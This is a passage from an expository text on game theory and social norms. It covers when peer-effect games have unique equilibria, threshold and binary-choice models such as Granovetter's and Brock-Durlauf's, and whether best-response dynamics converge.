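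According to the published article's introduction, the proof of this result covers any increasing norm that scales and is either convex everywhere or concave everywhere. The text after the theorem omits the curvature condition, as does the introduction to an earlier version, *Towards a General Theory of Peer Effects* (Boucher, Rendall and colleagues, 2023). The published appendix supports the narrower statement, since it proves existence without any condition on curvature but uses one in both uniqueness proofs.

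This leaves out some natural cases, such as the median of three actions, which is neither convex nor concave. It is not convex because the profiles (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) both have a median of 0, but their average, (1, 1, 0), has a median of 1. It is not concave because (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) both have a median of 2, but their average, (1, 2, 1), has a median of 1. The contraction theorem covers the median, but neither approach covers a group in which some people follow a CES norm with β = 3 and others follow one with β = 0.

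### A proof that compares ratios

The broader claim is still true and has a short proof. Let each best response be a_i = c_i + λΦ_i(a), where c_i and λ are positive, and each Φ_i scales with the actions and never falls when a peer's action rises.

Suppose e and e′ are two equilibria. Let R be the largest ratio e_i/e′_i for any player, and suppose R is above 1. By the second lemma, Φ_i(e) ≤ R × Φ_i(e′). For the player with the largest ratio, this gives

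e_i = c_i + λΦ_i(e) ≤ c_i + R × λΦ_i(e′) < R × (c_i + λΦ_i(e′)) = R × e′_i.

But e_i equals R × e′_i for this player, which is a contradiction. So no action is higher in e than in e′. The same argument with the two equilibria swapped shows that no action is lower, so the equilibria are the same.

The ratio proof of uniqueness doesn't require λ to be below 1, but that condition matters for existence. Suppose λ is below 1 and the norm is continuous and always lies between the peers' lowest and highest actions. Then best responses to actions between the smallest and the largest c_i/(1 − λ) stay in that range, so an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's theorem. If λ is 1 or more and actions have no upper limit, there is no equilibrium, as with the rule 1 + 1.2N_i. With an upper limit, an equilibrium exists, and the ratio proof still shows that it is unique, because the limit doesn't grow when peers'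 actions do.

The constant c_i must be positive because this makes the best response grow by less than a factor of R when all peers' actions grow by a factor of R. The five-player game with the rule −0.1 + 1.2N_i, whose constant is negative, had three equilibria on the interval from 0 to 1. If the constant were 0.1, the only equilibrium would be everyone choosing 1.

Stachurski, Wilms and Zhang (2022), in *Unique Solutions to Power-Transformed Affine Systems*, give an exact condition for the CES case when the weights need not add up to one. Suppose every player influences every other, directly or through a chain of links, and let ρ be the spectral radius of the weight matrix. In the notation used here, there is exactly one equilibrium with positive actions if λ × ρ^(1/β) is below 1, and none otherwise.

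If the weights of each player's peers add up to one, ρ is 1 and the condition is λ < 1. If five players are all linked to each other and every link has a weight of 1, ρ is 4. The limit on λ is then 0.25 at β = 1, 0.5 at β = 2 and 4 at β = −1.

Several other uniqueness results rest on the same idea. The square root has two fixed points, 0 and 1, but only one is positive. *Uniqueness of Positive Fixed Points for Increasing Concave Functions on Rn* (Kennan, 2001) extends this to strictly increasing and strictly concave functions of several variables that are zero at zero, provided that they exceed their inputs when the inputs are small and fall below them when the inputs are large. Such functions also grow by less than a factor of R when all their inputs grow by a factor of R.

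Engineers use the same property to study mobile phone networks. Each phone must transmit strongly enough to be heard over background noise and over the other phones' signals, so the power it needs rises with the power the others use. Yates (1995), in *A framework for uplink power control in cellular radio systems*, set out a general theory of how phones can adjust their power. Feyzmahdavian, Johansson and Charalambous (2012), in *Contractive Interference Functions and Rates of Convergence of Distributed Power Control Laws*, restate its three axioms:

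- The required power is always positive.
- It never falls when another phone transmits more strongly.
- If all phones multiply their power by a factor R above 1, the required power grows by less than that factor.

These axioms allow at most one fixed point, and the ratio proof carries over unchanged. The rule c_i + λΦ_i(a) satisfies all three axioms, with c_i playing the role of the background noise. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues show that existence needs a separate argument. For example, the rule 1 + 2p satisfies the axioms but has no positive fixed point.

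They also propose replacing the third axiom with one that guarantees that an equilibrium exists: if all phones raise their power by the same amount, the required power must rise by at most a fixed fraction of that amount. Their proof works like that of the first lemma, and it allows us to measure each phone's power in a different unit.

### Yes-or-no choices

If people can only choose 0 or 1, a CES norm of their actual choices depends only on the share of peers who choose 1, so it loses most of its meaning. When half of them choose 1, the norm is 0.5 at β = 1 and about 0.71 at β = 2. When β is negative, the norm is zero unless every peer chooses 1.

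*When the Norm is Wrong* therefore applies the CES norm to the probabilities with which neighbours are expected to adopt. Because households also have private motives, household i adopts with probability

p_i = F(k_i + s_i N_i), where F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here k_i is the average net payoff from adopting when the norm is zero, and s_i is the strength of social influence, which equals the taste for conformity plus a spillover for each neighbour. The theorem requires s_i to be positive.

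The equilibrium is unique if the elasticity of the best response stays below some number E < 1 for every household and every norm that can occur in equilibrium. This elasticity is the percentage by which p_i rises when N_i rises by 1 per cent, and in this model it equals s_i × N_i × (1 − p_i).

The proof compares the least and the greatest equilibrium. Let R be the largest ratio, across households, of a household's probability in the greatest equilibrium to its probability in the least. By the second lemma, the norms differ by at most a factor of R. Best responses move less than proportionally, so the probabilities differ by at most a factor of R^E. Therefore R is at most R^E, which is possible only if R = 1, so the two equilibria are the same. The argument works for every β, including values at which the CES norm is arbitrarily steep.

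We don't need to know the equilibrium to apply the condition. One round of best responses, first to probabilities of zero and then to probabilities of one, gives a range that contains every equilibrium norm. *When the Norm is Wrong* also gives three simpler tests:

- Every k_i is above −2. Each household then adopts with a probability above about 0.12 even if it expects no neighbour to adopt. This is enough for every β and any strength of influence.
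- Every s_i is below 1. This is also enough for every β. More generally, s_i times the highest possible norm must be below 1.
- Every s_i is below 4. This is enough when β is at least 1. For lower β, each household's probability of adopting must also be at least as high as its norm throughout the range.

The test on k_i resembles the condition that c_i is positive, because when a household may well adopt without any encouragement, its probability of adopting can grow only by a limited proportion. Suppose all households are identical. With k = −1.9 and s = 20, the equilibrium is unique, although s is five times the limit in the last test. With k = −3 and s = 6, there are three equilibria, at probabilities of about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93.

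The boundary case of k = −2 and s = 4 still has only one equilibrium, at 0.5, although the slope of the best response there is exactly 1. Feyzmahdavian and colleagues use the same function, in different units, as an example of a function that satisfies Yates's axioms but is not a contraction.

For β below 1, the extra requirement in the last test matters. Suppose two reluctant households are linked to each other and to the same 99 households, all of which are almost certain to adopt. Both reluctant households have k = −4.8 and s = 3.9, and β is −2. There are three equilibria, even though s is below 4:

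| Each reluctant household expects the other to adopt with probability | Norm | k + s × norm | Probability of adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.14 | −4.26 | 0.014 |
| 0.066 | 0.55 | −2.65 | 0.066 |
| 0.23 | 0.92 | −1.21 | 0.23 |

Each household has 100 neighbours, but at β = −2 a single neighbour who is unlikely to adopt can lower the norm from 0.92 to 0.14. If the households followed the mean instead, that neighbour could change the norm by at most 0.01, and in the only equilibrium both would adopt with a probability of about 0.28.

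## When does social influence produce several equilibria?

Suppose a large number of people each choose yes or no. A person's net payoff from yes is h + Jp + ε, where h is the average payoff from yes when nobody else chooses it, p is the share of people who choose yes, J is the strength of social influence, and ε is her own taste. If tastes follow a logistic distribution, this payoff is positive for a share Λ(h + Jp) of the population, where Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). In equilibrium, the share that people expect is also the share that results:

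p = Λ(h + Jp).

The solution p is also the probability that a person chooses yes, before she learns her own taste.

The slope of the right-hand side is J × Λ × (1 − Λ), which is at most J/4 when J is zero or positive. If J is also below 4, the right-hand side rises more slowly than p, so the two sides can be equal only once. If J is negative, the right-hand side falls as p rises, so again there is only one solution.

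For larger J, it helps to solve for h:

h = log(p/(1 − p)) − Jp.

At J = 6, the right-hand side rises until p reaches 0.21, falls until p reaches 0.79, and then rises again. It equals h at three values of p if h is between about −3.42 and −2.58, and at only one if h is outside that range.

| J | h | Equilibrium shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | −3.5 | 0.04 |
| 6 | −3 | 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93 |
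| 6 | −2.5 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.997 |

Several equilibria therefore require strong influence in this model, but strong influence isn't enough. At h = −3, the average person loses 3 by choosing yes alone and gains 3 if everyone chooses it, so a low share and a high share can both be equilibria. At h = 0, half the population would choose yes even if nobody else did. Their choice leads nearly everyone else to choose yes, so there is no low equilibrium. The bound on proportional responses in *When the Norm is Wrong* implies that any h above −2 gives a single equilibrium, however large J is.

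### The threshold with actions −1 and +1

Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, derived this result for actions of −1 and +1. An action a has the payoff h′a + J′ma plus a random term, where m is the average action. A parameter β measures how alike people's tastes are. The equilibrium condition is

m = tanh(βh′ + βJ′m).

The slope of the hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1, so the equilibrium is unique if βJ′ is at most 1. If βJ′ is greater than 1, there are three equilibria when h′ is close enough to zero and one when it is far enough from zero.

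Because m = 2p − 1 and switching from −1 to +1 changes the action by 2, the parameters convert as J = 4βJ′ and h = 2βh′ − 2βJ′. The threshold of 1 for βJ′ is therefore the same as the threshold of 4 for J above. The case J = 6 and h = −3 becomes βJ′ = 1.5 and h′ = 0. At this βJ′, three equilibria exist only if βh′ is between about −0.21 and 0.21, so the case h = 0, where βh′ = 1.5, has only one. A researcher who compares an estimate in one notation with the threshold in the other will be wrong by a factor of four.

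### Granovetter's crowd

We can also describe each person by her threshold, the share of others who must choose yes for her to do so. If p and a higher share p′ are both equilibria, then the share of people with thresholds between them must be p′ − p, because these people choose yes at p′ and no at p. For example, equilibria at 0.2 and 0.7 require half the population to have thresholds in that range. When J is below 4, thresholds are so spread out that the share of people in any range is smaller than the range's length, so there cannot be two equilibria.

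Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, and riots if at least that many others do. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The only equilibrium is for everyone to riot. To see this, suppose some people stayed out, and let t be the lowest threshold among them. The t people with lower thresholds would all be rioting, so the person with threshold t would join them.

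If the threshold of 1 becomes 2, the person with threshold 0 still riots, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters, so that person rioting alone is an equilibrium. Everyone rioting is still an equilibrium because each person then sees 99 others. Granovetter reports only the outcome with one rioter because he starts with nobody rioting and lets people join in turn.

The two crowds are almost identical, but he thinks newspapers would describe one as a crowd of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

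Chance can have the same effect as the changed threshold. Granovetter supposes that crowds of 100 gather at random from a city where thresholds from 0 to 99% are equally common. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0 and no riot starts. In another 14%, one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot stops with one person. Two cities with identical populations can have very different histories of rioting. Friendships also affected the outcome in simulations. When people gave their friends more weight than strangers, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 most often produced a single rioter.

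This sensitivity depends partly on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave each person a small chance of joining too early or failing to join on time. They found that a little randomness made the group's behaviour more predictable, since someone who joins early by chance can bring participation up to the next person's threshold.

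### How variety can restore uniqueness

If everyone had the same taste (ε = 0), then at J = 6 and h = −3 they would all switch from no to yes at p = ½. There would be one equilibrium in which nobody chooses yes and another in which everyone does. When tastes vary, people switch at different values of p, so the average response is flatter than any one person's. If we multiply every ε by a factor s, the equilibrium condition becomes p = Λ((h + Jp)/s), and the equilibrium is unique whenever J/s is below 4. Raising s from 1 to 2 replaces the three equilibria at 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93 with a single one at 0.50.

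The equilibrium that survives can be extreme. Granovetter considers a crowd whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25%. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, there are equilibria with about 4%, 9% and nearly 100% of people rioting. If it is 13 points, only the last remains, because enough people have very low thresholds for the riot to spread to the others. If nobody is rioting at first, the outcome therefore jumps from a few rioters to almost everyone when the standard deviation passes about 12.2 points, even though the average threshold stays the same.

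Ciccone and Costain (2004), in *On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities*, show that variety doesn't have this effect in general when people can choose any amount. For a game of the kind they study, suppose a person with productivity z chooses

z² × 1.6x²/(1 + x²),

where x is the average choice. If everyone has z = 1, the only equilibrium is x = 0. If half the people have z = 0.25 and half have z = 1.75, average productivity is still 1, but the average of z² rises to 1.5625. The average response becomes 2.5x²/(1 + x²), which gives equilibria at 0, 0.5 and 2. Here variety creates equilibria, because productive people respond so much more strongly that they outweigh the others.

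Ciccone and Costain confirm that, with yes-or-no choices, enough variety among people limits the feedback between them. But if the number of people who can be swayed stays the same, spreading out their thresholds leaves fewer of them in some ranges and more in others, so the feedback at a particular equilibrium can rise. Variety limits feedback most reliably when it makes some people choose yes, or no, whatever the others do.

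### Private information and differences in taste

In a large population, the condition p = Λ(h + Jp) still applies whether or not people can observe one another's tastes, because the share with thresholds below p is nearly the same either way.

In a small group, the number of equilibria can depend on whether tastes are private or public. Suppose two friends each gain −1.5 + ε from choosing yes alone and 1.5 + ε from choosing it together, where ε is the friend's own taste. If tastes are private, each chooses yes with probability p = Λ(−1.5 + 3p), and the only solution is p = 0.5. If both tastes are public and lie between −1.5 and 1.5, both choosing yes and both choosing no are equilibria. Tastes fall in this range for about 40% of pairs, even though J is only 3.

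Private information can also restore uniqueness when people's payoffs are almost identical. Suppose two people decide whether to invest. Investing pays x if the other also invests and x − 1 otherwise, and not investing pays 0. If both know that x is, say, 0.4, then both investing is an equilibrium, and so is neither investing.

Suppose that each person sees only her own estimate of x, which has a small independent error, and has no other information about x. Someone whose estimate is below 0 doesn't invest. If nobody with an estimate below k invests, a person with an estimate of k thinks there is at least an even chance that the other won't invest. She expects a payoff of at most k − ½, which is negative if k is below ½, so she doesn't invest either. Repeating the argument from k = 0 upwards rules out investment at every estimate below ½. The same reasoning from 1 downwards shows that everyone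 with an estimate above ½ invests.

This argument also works without uncertainty. Suppose people live along a line and everyone knows everyone's payoffs. A person at position x who invests earns x − 1 plus the share of her near neighbours who invest. A person at the boundary between investors and non-investors has half her neighbours on each side, so the boundary must be at x = ½. Morris and Shin's *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games* treats private information, local interaction and random matching as cases of one general class of games, and gives one explanation of how differences between people produce uniqueness in all three.

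In both examples, a tiny difference between neighbours or between estimates is enough to guarantee a unique equilibrium, because a chain of small steps connects everyone to people who would never invest and to people who always would. Independent differences in taste don't create such a chain, so they must be large to guarantee uniqueness. Several equilibria can return if people also see public news about x that is precise enough compared with their private estimates.

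### Customs, esteem and work

Akerlof (1980), in *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence*, describes models of social customs as "inherently multi-equilibrial". A custom that people would otherwise gain by breaking can persist if breaking it damages their reputation, and the damage grows with the share of the community that believes in the custom. Suppose an employer would gain 2 by paying less than the customary fair wage, but would lose reputation worth 5 times the share of believers. The employer obeys the custom if everyone believes in it and ignores it if nobody does. When belief follows behaviour over time, either situation can last. Akerlof uses this to explain involuntary unemployment, since a custom that persists can keep wages too high for everyone to find work.

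In Akerlof's model, sanctions jump with even the slightest violation of the custom. Romer (1984), in *The Theory of Social Custom*, shows that unprofitable customs can also survive when sanctions grow continuously with the size of the violation.

B. Douglas Bernheim's *A Theory of Conformity* (1994) assumes that people want esteem, which depends on what others infer about their tastes from their behaviour. Tastes vary, and others can't observe them directly. If esteem matters enough, people with a range of tastes all choose the same action, because even a small departure would suggest that they are unusual. Only people with extreme tastes depart from the norm. More than one action can serve as the norm, and different groups can settle on different ones. Unlike in the games treated so far, a payoff depends on how others interpret an action, which a share or an average doesn't capture.

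Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull (1999), in *Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State*, study the norm that people should live off their own work, which people feel more strongly when more of the population follows it. Suppose, for example, that 60% of a large town earn so much that they always work. The other 40% would each gain 2 by living on benefits, but would feel a stigma of 2.5 times the share of people who work. It is an equilibrium for everyone to work, because the stigma is then 2.5, more than the gain from benefits. It is also an equilibrium for only the 60% to work, because the stigma is then 1.5, less than the gain.

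In Lindbeck and colleagues' model, people also vote on the size of the benefits, so the norm affects both how many people work and how large a benefit they vote for. Their earlier paper, *Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting* (1996), shows that this can lead to several equilibria, and that a gradual change in outside conditions can cause a sudden change in the political outcome.

### Norms that reinforce or displace each other

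These models treat one norm at a time. La Ferrara, Lim and Viviano (2026), in *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities*, extend Brock and Durlauf's model to people who can follow norm A, norm B, both or neither. Apart from individual taste shocks, following both has the payoff

δ_A + δ_B + Γ + s_A p_A + s_B p_B + s_AB p_AB.

The δ terms are the private values of the two norms, and Γ is any extra private value from combining them. p_A, p_B and p_AB are the shares of people who follow only A, only B, or both, and the s terms measure the social return from matching them.

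The norms are complements if making one more attractive makes the other more common in equilibrium, and substitutes if it makes the other less common. La Ferrara and colleagues prove that, at a stable equilibrium, the norms are complements if Γ is positive and s_AB is at least s_A + s_B, and substitutes if Γ is negative and s_AB is at most s_A + s_B. If Γ is zero, whether they are complements or substitutes depends on how s_AB compares with s_A + s_B. An equilibrium always exists in this model, but it need not be unique.

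Combining two norms can create several equilibria. Suppose each norm has a social influence of 3.5 and independent logistic taste shocks. If people choose the norms separately, each has a single equilibrium, because 3.5 is below 4, the limit for uniqueness. Suppose instead that almost nobody wants one norm without the other. The sum of the two taste shocks varies more than either shock alone, which raises the limit to 6, but the social influence on the joint choice is 7. If the average private value of the pair is −3.5, about 18%, 50% or 82% of people follow both norms in equilibrium.

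La Ferrara and colleagues apply the model to survey data from Sierra Leone and Nigeria. They find that female genital cutting and child marriage are strong complements in Sierra Leone, where girls are cut in adolescence as part of an initiation that people regard as a step towards marriage. The link is weaker in Nigeria, where girls are cut at much younger ages. In simulations for Sierra Leone, lowering the private value of cutting greatly reduces both practices, while lowering the private value of child marriage has a much smaller effect.

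These estimates rely on bans on child marriage. La Ferrara and colleagues assume that a ban changes the private value of child marriage but not the private value of cutting. The assumption would fail if the campaign for a ban also turned families against cutting.

For polygyny and child marriage in Nigeria, they conclude that the norms are substitutes because s_AB is below s_A + s_B and the estimate of Γ is not statistically significant. This treats Γ as zero. If Γ were slightly positive, the theorem would not determine whether the norms are complements or substitutes.

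### Sudden change and dependence on history

When several equilibria exist, a small change in conditions can have a large effect. Suppose J = 6, h = −3, and 7% of people choose yes. If h slowly rises, the share choosing yes grows gradually, reaching 21% as h reaches about −2.58. The low equilibrium then disappears and the share jumps to about 96%.

If h falls again, the share stays high below the value where it jumped up, and drops from 79% to 4% only when h reaches about −3.42. When h is between the two values where the share jumps, we can't tell which equilibrium people are in without knowing what happened before.

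The town with the work norm behaves the same way. When everyone works, the stigma of living on benefits is 2.5. If higher benefits raise the gain from living on them from 2 to 2.6, the gain exceeds the stigma and 40% of people stop working. If the government then restores the old benefits, the gain returns to 2, but the stigma is now only 1.5, so nobody goes back to work. They return only if the gain falls below 1.5. *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics*, a later paper by Lindbeck and colleagues, points to the risk that a norm erodes as the number of people on benefits rises.

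A forecast therefore needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium. Suppose a subsidy raises h from −3 to −2.8. The equilibria move from 7%, 50% and 93% to about 10%, 40% and 95%. The subsidy raises the share by 3 percentage points if people stay in the low equilibrium, and by 88 points if they move to the high one. The middle equilibrium is unstable, so it is a poor prediction, because a small disturbance sends people away from it.

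To select one of several equilibria, researchers can start from nobody choosing yes, as Granovetter does, follow the equilibrium closest to past behaviour, or add small private errors and use the equilibrium that survives. The best rule depends on the setting. Past behaviour is a natural guide for an old custom, but a new product has no past, so starting from nobody choosing yes makes more sense.

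Even when the forecast is clear, people's responses alone don't show which equilibrium is better. If choosing no always gives a payoff of 0 and choosing yes gives a higher payoff when more people choose it, everyone is at least as well off when 93% choose yes as when 7% do. If people instead only want to match others, the payoffs apart from taste might be 3p for yes and 3(1 − p) for no. The difference is 6p − 3, which gives the same three equilibria, but the low and high equilibria are equally good on average. A policy that moves people from the low equilibrium to the high one is therefore beneficial only in the first case.

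### Should a model allow several equilibria?

There is a good case for treating several equilibria as a finding about norms, because they can explain why similar communities behave differently, why burdensome customs survive, and why some customs collapse quickly. Granovetter mentions family-planning programmes that had different results in places where average preferences were nearly the same. A researcher who assumes a single equilibrium has to attribute such differences to preferences or to the programmes themselves. Bisin, Moro and Topa, in *The Empirical Content of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, allow for several equilibria when they estimate a model of teenage smoking. They find strong social influence both within schools and among friends, and the model often has several equilibria at the parameter values they estimate.

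The case for assuming uniqueness is mainly practical. Xu points out that it is hard to find all the equilibria of a game on a large, irregular network. A model with several equilibria is also statistically incomplete, because it doesn't give the probability of each outcome unless the researcher adds a rule for choosing between equilibria. If that rule is wrong, the estimates of social influence may be wrong too.

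Large differences between similar groups are also weak evidence of several equilibria. At J = 3.5, the equilibrium is unique for every h, but raising h from −2 to −1.5 increases the share choosing yes from 24% to 76%. Without social influence, the same change in h would raise the share by at most 12 percentage points. Two villages could therefore seem to be in different equilibria when they differ only slightly in their private reasons for adopting.

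A temporary change in incentives offers better evidence. If the equilibrium is unique and people have time to adjust, behaviour should return to its old level once the incentives do. If there are several equilibria, a large enough temporary change can have a permanent effect. A lasting effect isn't conclusive, though, because people may have learned something or formed a habit in the meantime, which would change h.

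Assuming a unique equilibrium is most reasonable when private motives are strong and varied compared with social influence. The assumption is much harder to defend for a custom that people follow mainly because others do, since it rules out the main explanation for the custom before anyone looks at the data.

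## Will players reach the equilibrium, and can it be computed?

A game can have exactly one equilibrium that its players never reach. Three properties are easy to confuse:

- An equilibrium is unique if the game has no other.
- It is stable if players who keep best-responding to one another's latest actions approach it from any starting profile.
- A game is dominance solvable if players can find the equilibrium by reasoning alone. An action is dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. Each player rules out her dominated actions, then those that become dominated once the others have ruled out theirs, and so on, until her choice narrows to a single action.

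Global stability implies uniqueness because players who start at an equilibrium stay there, so they would never leave a second one. Dominance solvability also implies uniqueness, because eliminating strictly dominated actions never removes an equilibrium action. A game with a unique equilibrium may have neither property.

### What a contraction guarantees

If r = L_b × L_Φ is below 1, then after t rounds of simultaneous best responses, the maximum distance to the equilibrium is at most r^t times its starting value. With r = 0.5, ten rounds reduce this distance by a factor of at least 1,024. In the three-person conformity game, if everyone starts at 0, the distance falls from 0.48 to about 0.0004 in ten rounds. With r = 0.9, reducing the distance by a factor of 1,000 can take 66 rounds.

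With a contraction, it is also possible to decide when to stop iterating without knowing the equilibrium. If no action changed by more than s in the last round, no action is now more than s × r/(1 − r) from its equilibrium value. This bound is s when r is 0.5 and 9s when r is 0.9.

The players can move at different times. If all actions are within D of their equilibrium values, any player who moves chooses an action within r × D of their own equilibrium value, so all actions are within r × D once everyone has moved. Parise and Ozdaglar note that convergence also holds if players move in random order and respond to somewhat outdated information.

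If action sets are bounded and each payoff has a single peak in the player's own action, a contraction also makes the game dominance solvable. Suppose actions in the conformity game lie between 0 and 1. Person 1's best response is 0.1 plus half the others' mean, so it is between 0.1 and 0.6 whatever they do. Any action above 0.6 is always worse than 0.6, and any action below 0.1 is always worse than 0.1. The same argument limits person 2 to actions from 0.2 to 0.7 and person 3 to 0.3 to 0.8. Their mean is then between 0.25 and 0.75, which limits person 1 to 0.225 to 0.475. Each round of reasoning halves the ranges, just as each round of adjustment at least halves the error.

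Without a limit on actions, this reasoning may not lead to the equilibrium. If everyone's best response is 1 + 0.5N_i and actions can be any non-negative number, each action x of 2 or more is a best response to others choosing 2(x − 1) on average, which is also at least 2. So none of these actions is ever ruled out, although the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 2.

### A unique equilibrium that players may never reach

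In the network game with K = 0.5 and five players who are all linked, each player's best response is

a_i = max(0, 1 − 0.5 × the others' total).

The only equilibrium has everyone choosing ⅓. If all start at 0 and update simultaneously, each faces a total of 0 from the others and chooses 1. Each then faces a total of 4 and chooses 0, so they alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

If the players move one after another instead, they converge:

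| After round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.383 | 0.254 | 0.158 |
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.430 | 0.406 | 0.330 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.294 | 0.362 | 0.384 | 0.357 | 0.301 |

Players who move in turn reach the equilibrium because each move raises the game's potential, which is highest there, at about 0.83. When player 1 moves first, the potential rises from 0 to 0.5. When all five move at once, each player's change would raise the potential on its own, but together the changes overshoot and the potential falls from 0 to −2.5.

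Smaller steps also prevent overshooting. If all five players move at once but go only halfway to their best responses, their actions are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on, and their distance from equilibrium halves each round.

Dominance solvability fails here too. A player's best response is 1 if the others choose 0, and 0 if they choose 1. Every action from 0 to 1 is a best response to some choice by the others in that range, so players can't narrow the range by reasoning alone.

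### Cournot's firms

The five players could be firms that have no costs and face the price 2 − X, where X is total output. Economists have long known that such firms may fail to settle down. In 1960 Theocharis considered firms with linear demand and constant unit costs, each of which assumes that its rivals will repeat their last output. The table shows what happens if the price is 12 − X, firms have no costs, and each starts with an output of 2:

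| Firms | Equilibrium output | Output of each firm in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2, 5, 3.5, 4.25, 3.875, ... |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, ... |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2, 3, 1.5, 3.75, 0.375, 5.44, 0, 6, 0, ... |

If all n firms produce one unit too much, each produces r = (n − 1)/2 units too little in the next round. The error shrinks with two firms, stays the same size with three and grows with four. Differences between firms halve each round for any number of firms, so only the total can be unstable.

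Cánovas, Puu and Ruíz point out in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* that the economist Palander published the argument in 1939. His general criterion was that n − 1 times the slope of the best response must be below 1 in absolute value, which is the contraction condition when the aggregate is a sum.

Palander and Theocharis ignored the constraint that output can't be negative. Cánovas and colleagues add this constraint and show that, with five or more firms that have the same costs, almost every starting point leads to the same cycle, in which all firms produce nothing in one period and the monopoly output in the next. The only exceptions are starting points at which total output already equals its equilibrium level.

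Differences in cost can remove the cycle. In one of their examples, the price is 1 − X, and three firms have a unit cost of 0.8 while a fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. If all four start at an output of 0, the three expensive firms soon stop producing permanently and the fourth settles at an output of 0.4.

These cycles show more about the mechanical rule than about markets, because a firm that has watched the price swing for several periods is unlikely to keep assuming that its rivals will repeat their last output. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) models some firms as following this rule while others choose the equilibrium output or predict correctly, and obtains Theocharis's threshold as a special case. For example, if three of five firms always produce their equilibrium output, the other two adjust to each other like a duopoly and converge.

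### Which kinds of adjustment converge on a network

Parise and Ozdaglar compare players who move all at once, players who move in turn, and players who move continuously towards their best responses, at a speed equal to the remaining gap. For games with a unique equilibrium, convergence depends on why it is unique:

| Reason for uniqueness | Continuous | In turn | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
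| The best-response map is a contraction | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| The game has a strongly concave potential | Converges | Converges | May cycle |
| A slightly stronger form of Rosen's condition holds, without a potential | Converges if payoffs are quadratic in the player's own action | May cycle | May cycle |

The smallest-eigenvalue test therefore guarantees less than the row-sum test about whether players will reach the equilibrium, although it allows stronger interactions between substitutes. If players also differ in how strongly they respond, Parise and Ozdaglar prove only that continuous adjustment returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance, and they need an extra condition on inactive players.

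If a game has no potential, players who take turns choosing their best responses may never reach equilibrium. In one of their examples, four players are all linked to one another. Player 1's best response is 1 plus 1.5 times the others' total. Each other player's is 1 minus 0.5 times the others' total, or 0 if that is negative. In the only equilibrium, player 1 chooses about 1.53 and the rest choose about 0.12. If they all start at 0 and move in turn, the first round ends at (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125). In the second round, player 1 raises her action to 2.3125 and the others drop to 0. Since the others are at 0, player 1 then returns to 1, the third round ends at (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125), and the cycle repeats.

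If players continuously adjust towards their best responses, play in this game converges to equilibrium. The proof uses the sum of what each player could gain by switching to her best response. This sum is zero only in equilibrium, and it keeps falling as players adjust.

### What players can work out by reasoning

Moulin (1984), in *Dominance solvability and cournot stability*, connects dominance solvability with the convergence of best-response adjustment. If each player chooses from an interval and her payoff has a single peak, ruling out dominated actions is the same as ruling out actions that are never best responses. Borgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, use this to show that a game between identical firms whose best responses fall as their rivals' total output rises is dominance solvable exactly when simultaneous adjustment converges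 from every starting point.

If reasoning narrows the range to one output, adjustment must converge to it, because after each round of best responses, firms' outputs lie within the range left by the corresponding round of reasoning. If reasoning stops at a range from l to h, adjustment can cycle forever, because each firm wants to produce h when all produce l, and l when all produce h.

Adding firms to a market with fixed demand therefore makes the outcome harder to predict by reasoning. Borgers and Janssen report B. Douglas Bernheim's 1984 result that, with linear demand and costs and enough firms, every output from zero to the monopoly level survives repeated elimination of outputs that are never best responses, even though the game has a unique equilibrium.

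The result can change if the number of consumers grows along with the number of firms. Suppose n firms face a price of 12 minus their average output, and each firm's marginal cost is c times its output. The contraction factor is r = (n − 1)/(cn + 2). If c = 2, r is below ½ for any number of firms, so the market is always dominance solvable. If c = ½, r reaches 1 at six firms, so the market is dominance solvable only with five or fewer.

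For large markets of this kind, Borgers and Janssen find that the answer generally depends on the "cobweb" process, in which firms choose their output by assuming that last period's price will continue. If this process converges from every starting point, sufficiently large markets are dominance solvable. Otherwise, a range of outputs survives. In the example, the process converges when c is above 1, because supply then responds less to the price than demand does.

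When actions are strategic complements and the equilibrium is unique, players can reach it by repeatedly ruling out strictly dominated actions. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) prove in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* that the actions that survive this process lie between the least and the greatest equilibrium, as do equilibria in which players randomise. If the least and greatest equilibria are the same, the game is dominance solvable.

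For the five neighbours with adoption thresholds 0, 1, 3, 3 and 5, reasoning settles what persons 1, 2 and 5 do. It leaves the choices of persons 3 and 4 open, because each will adopt only if the other does. With the discount that lowers person 3's threshold to 2, reasoning settles every choice.

Milgrom and Roberts show that the same bounds apply to a wide class of learning rules, including best responses to the latest actions, responses to the others' average past behaviour, and Bayesian learning. Behaviour eventually lies between the least and the greatest equilibrium, so if there is only one equilibrium, behaviour converges to it from any starting point. If there are several, behaviour may not converge. With the original thresholds, if person 3 has adopted and person 4 hasn't, and both keep responding at the same time, each will switch between adopting and not adopting for ever.

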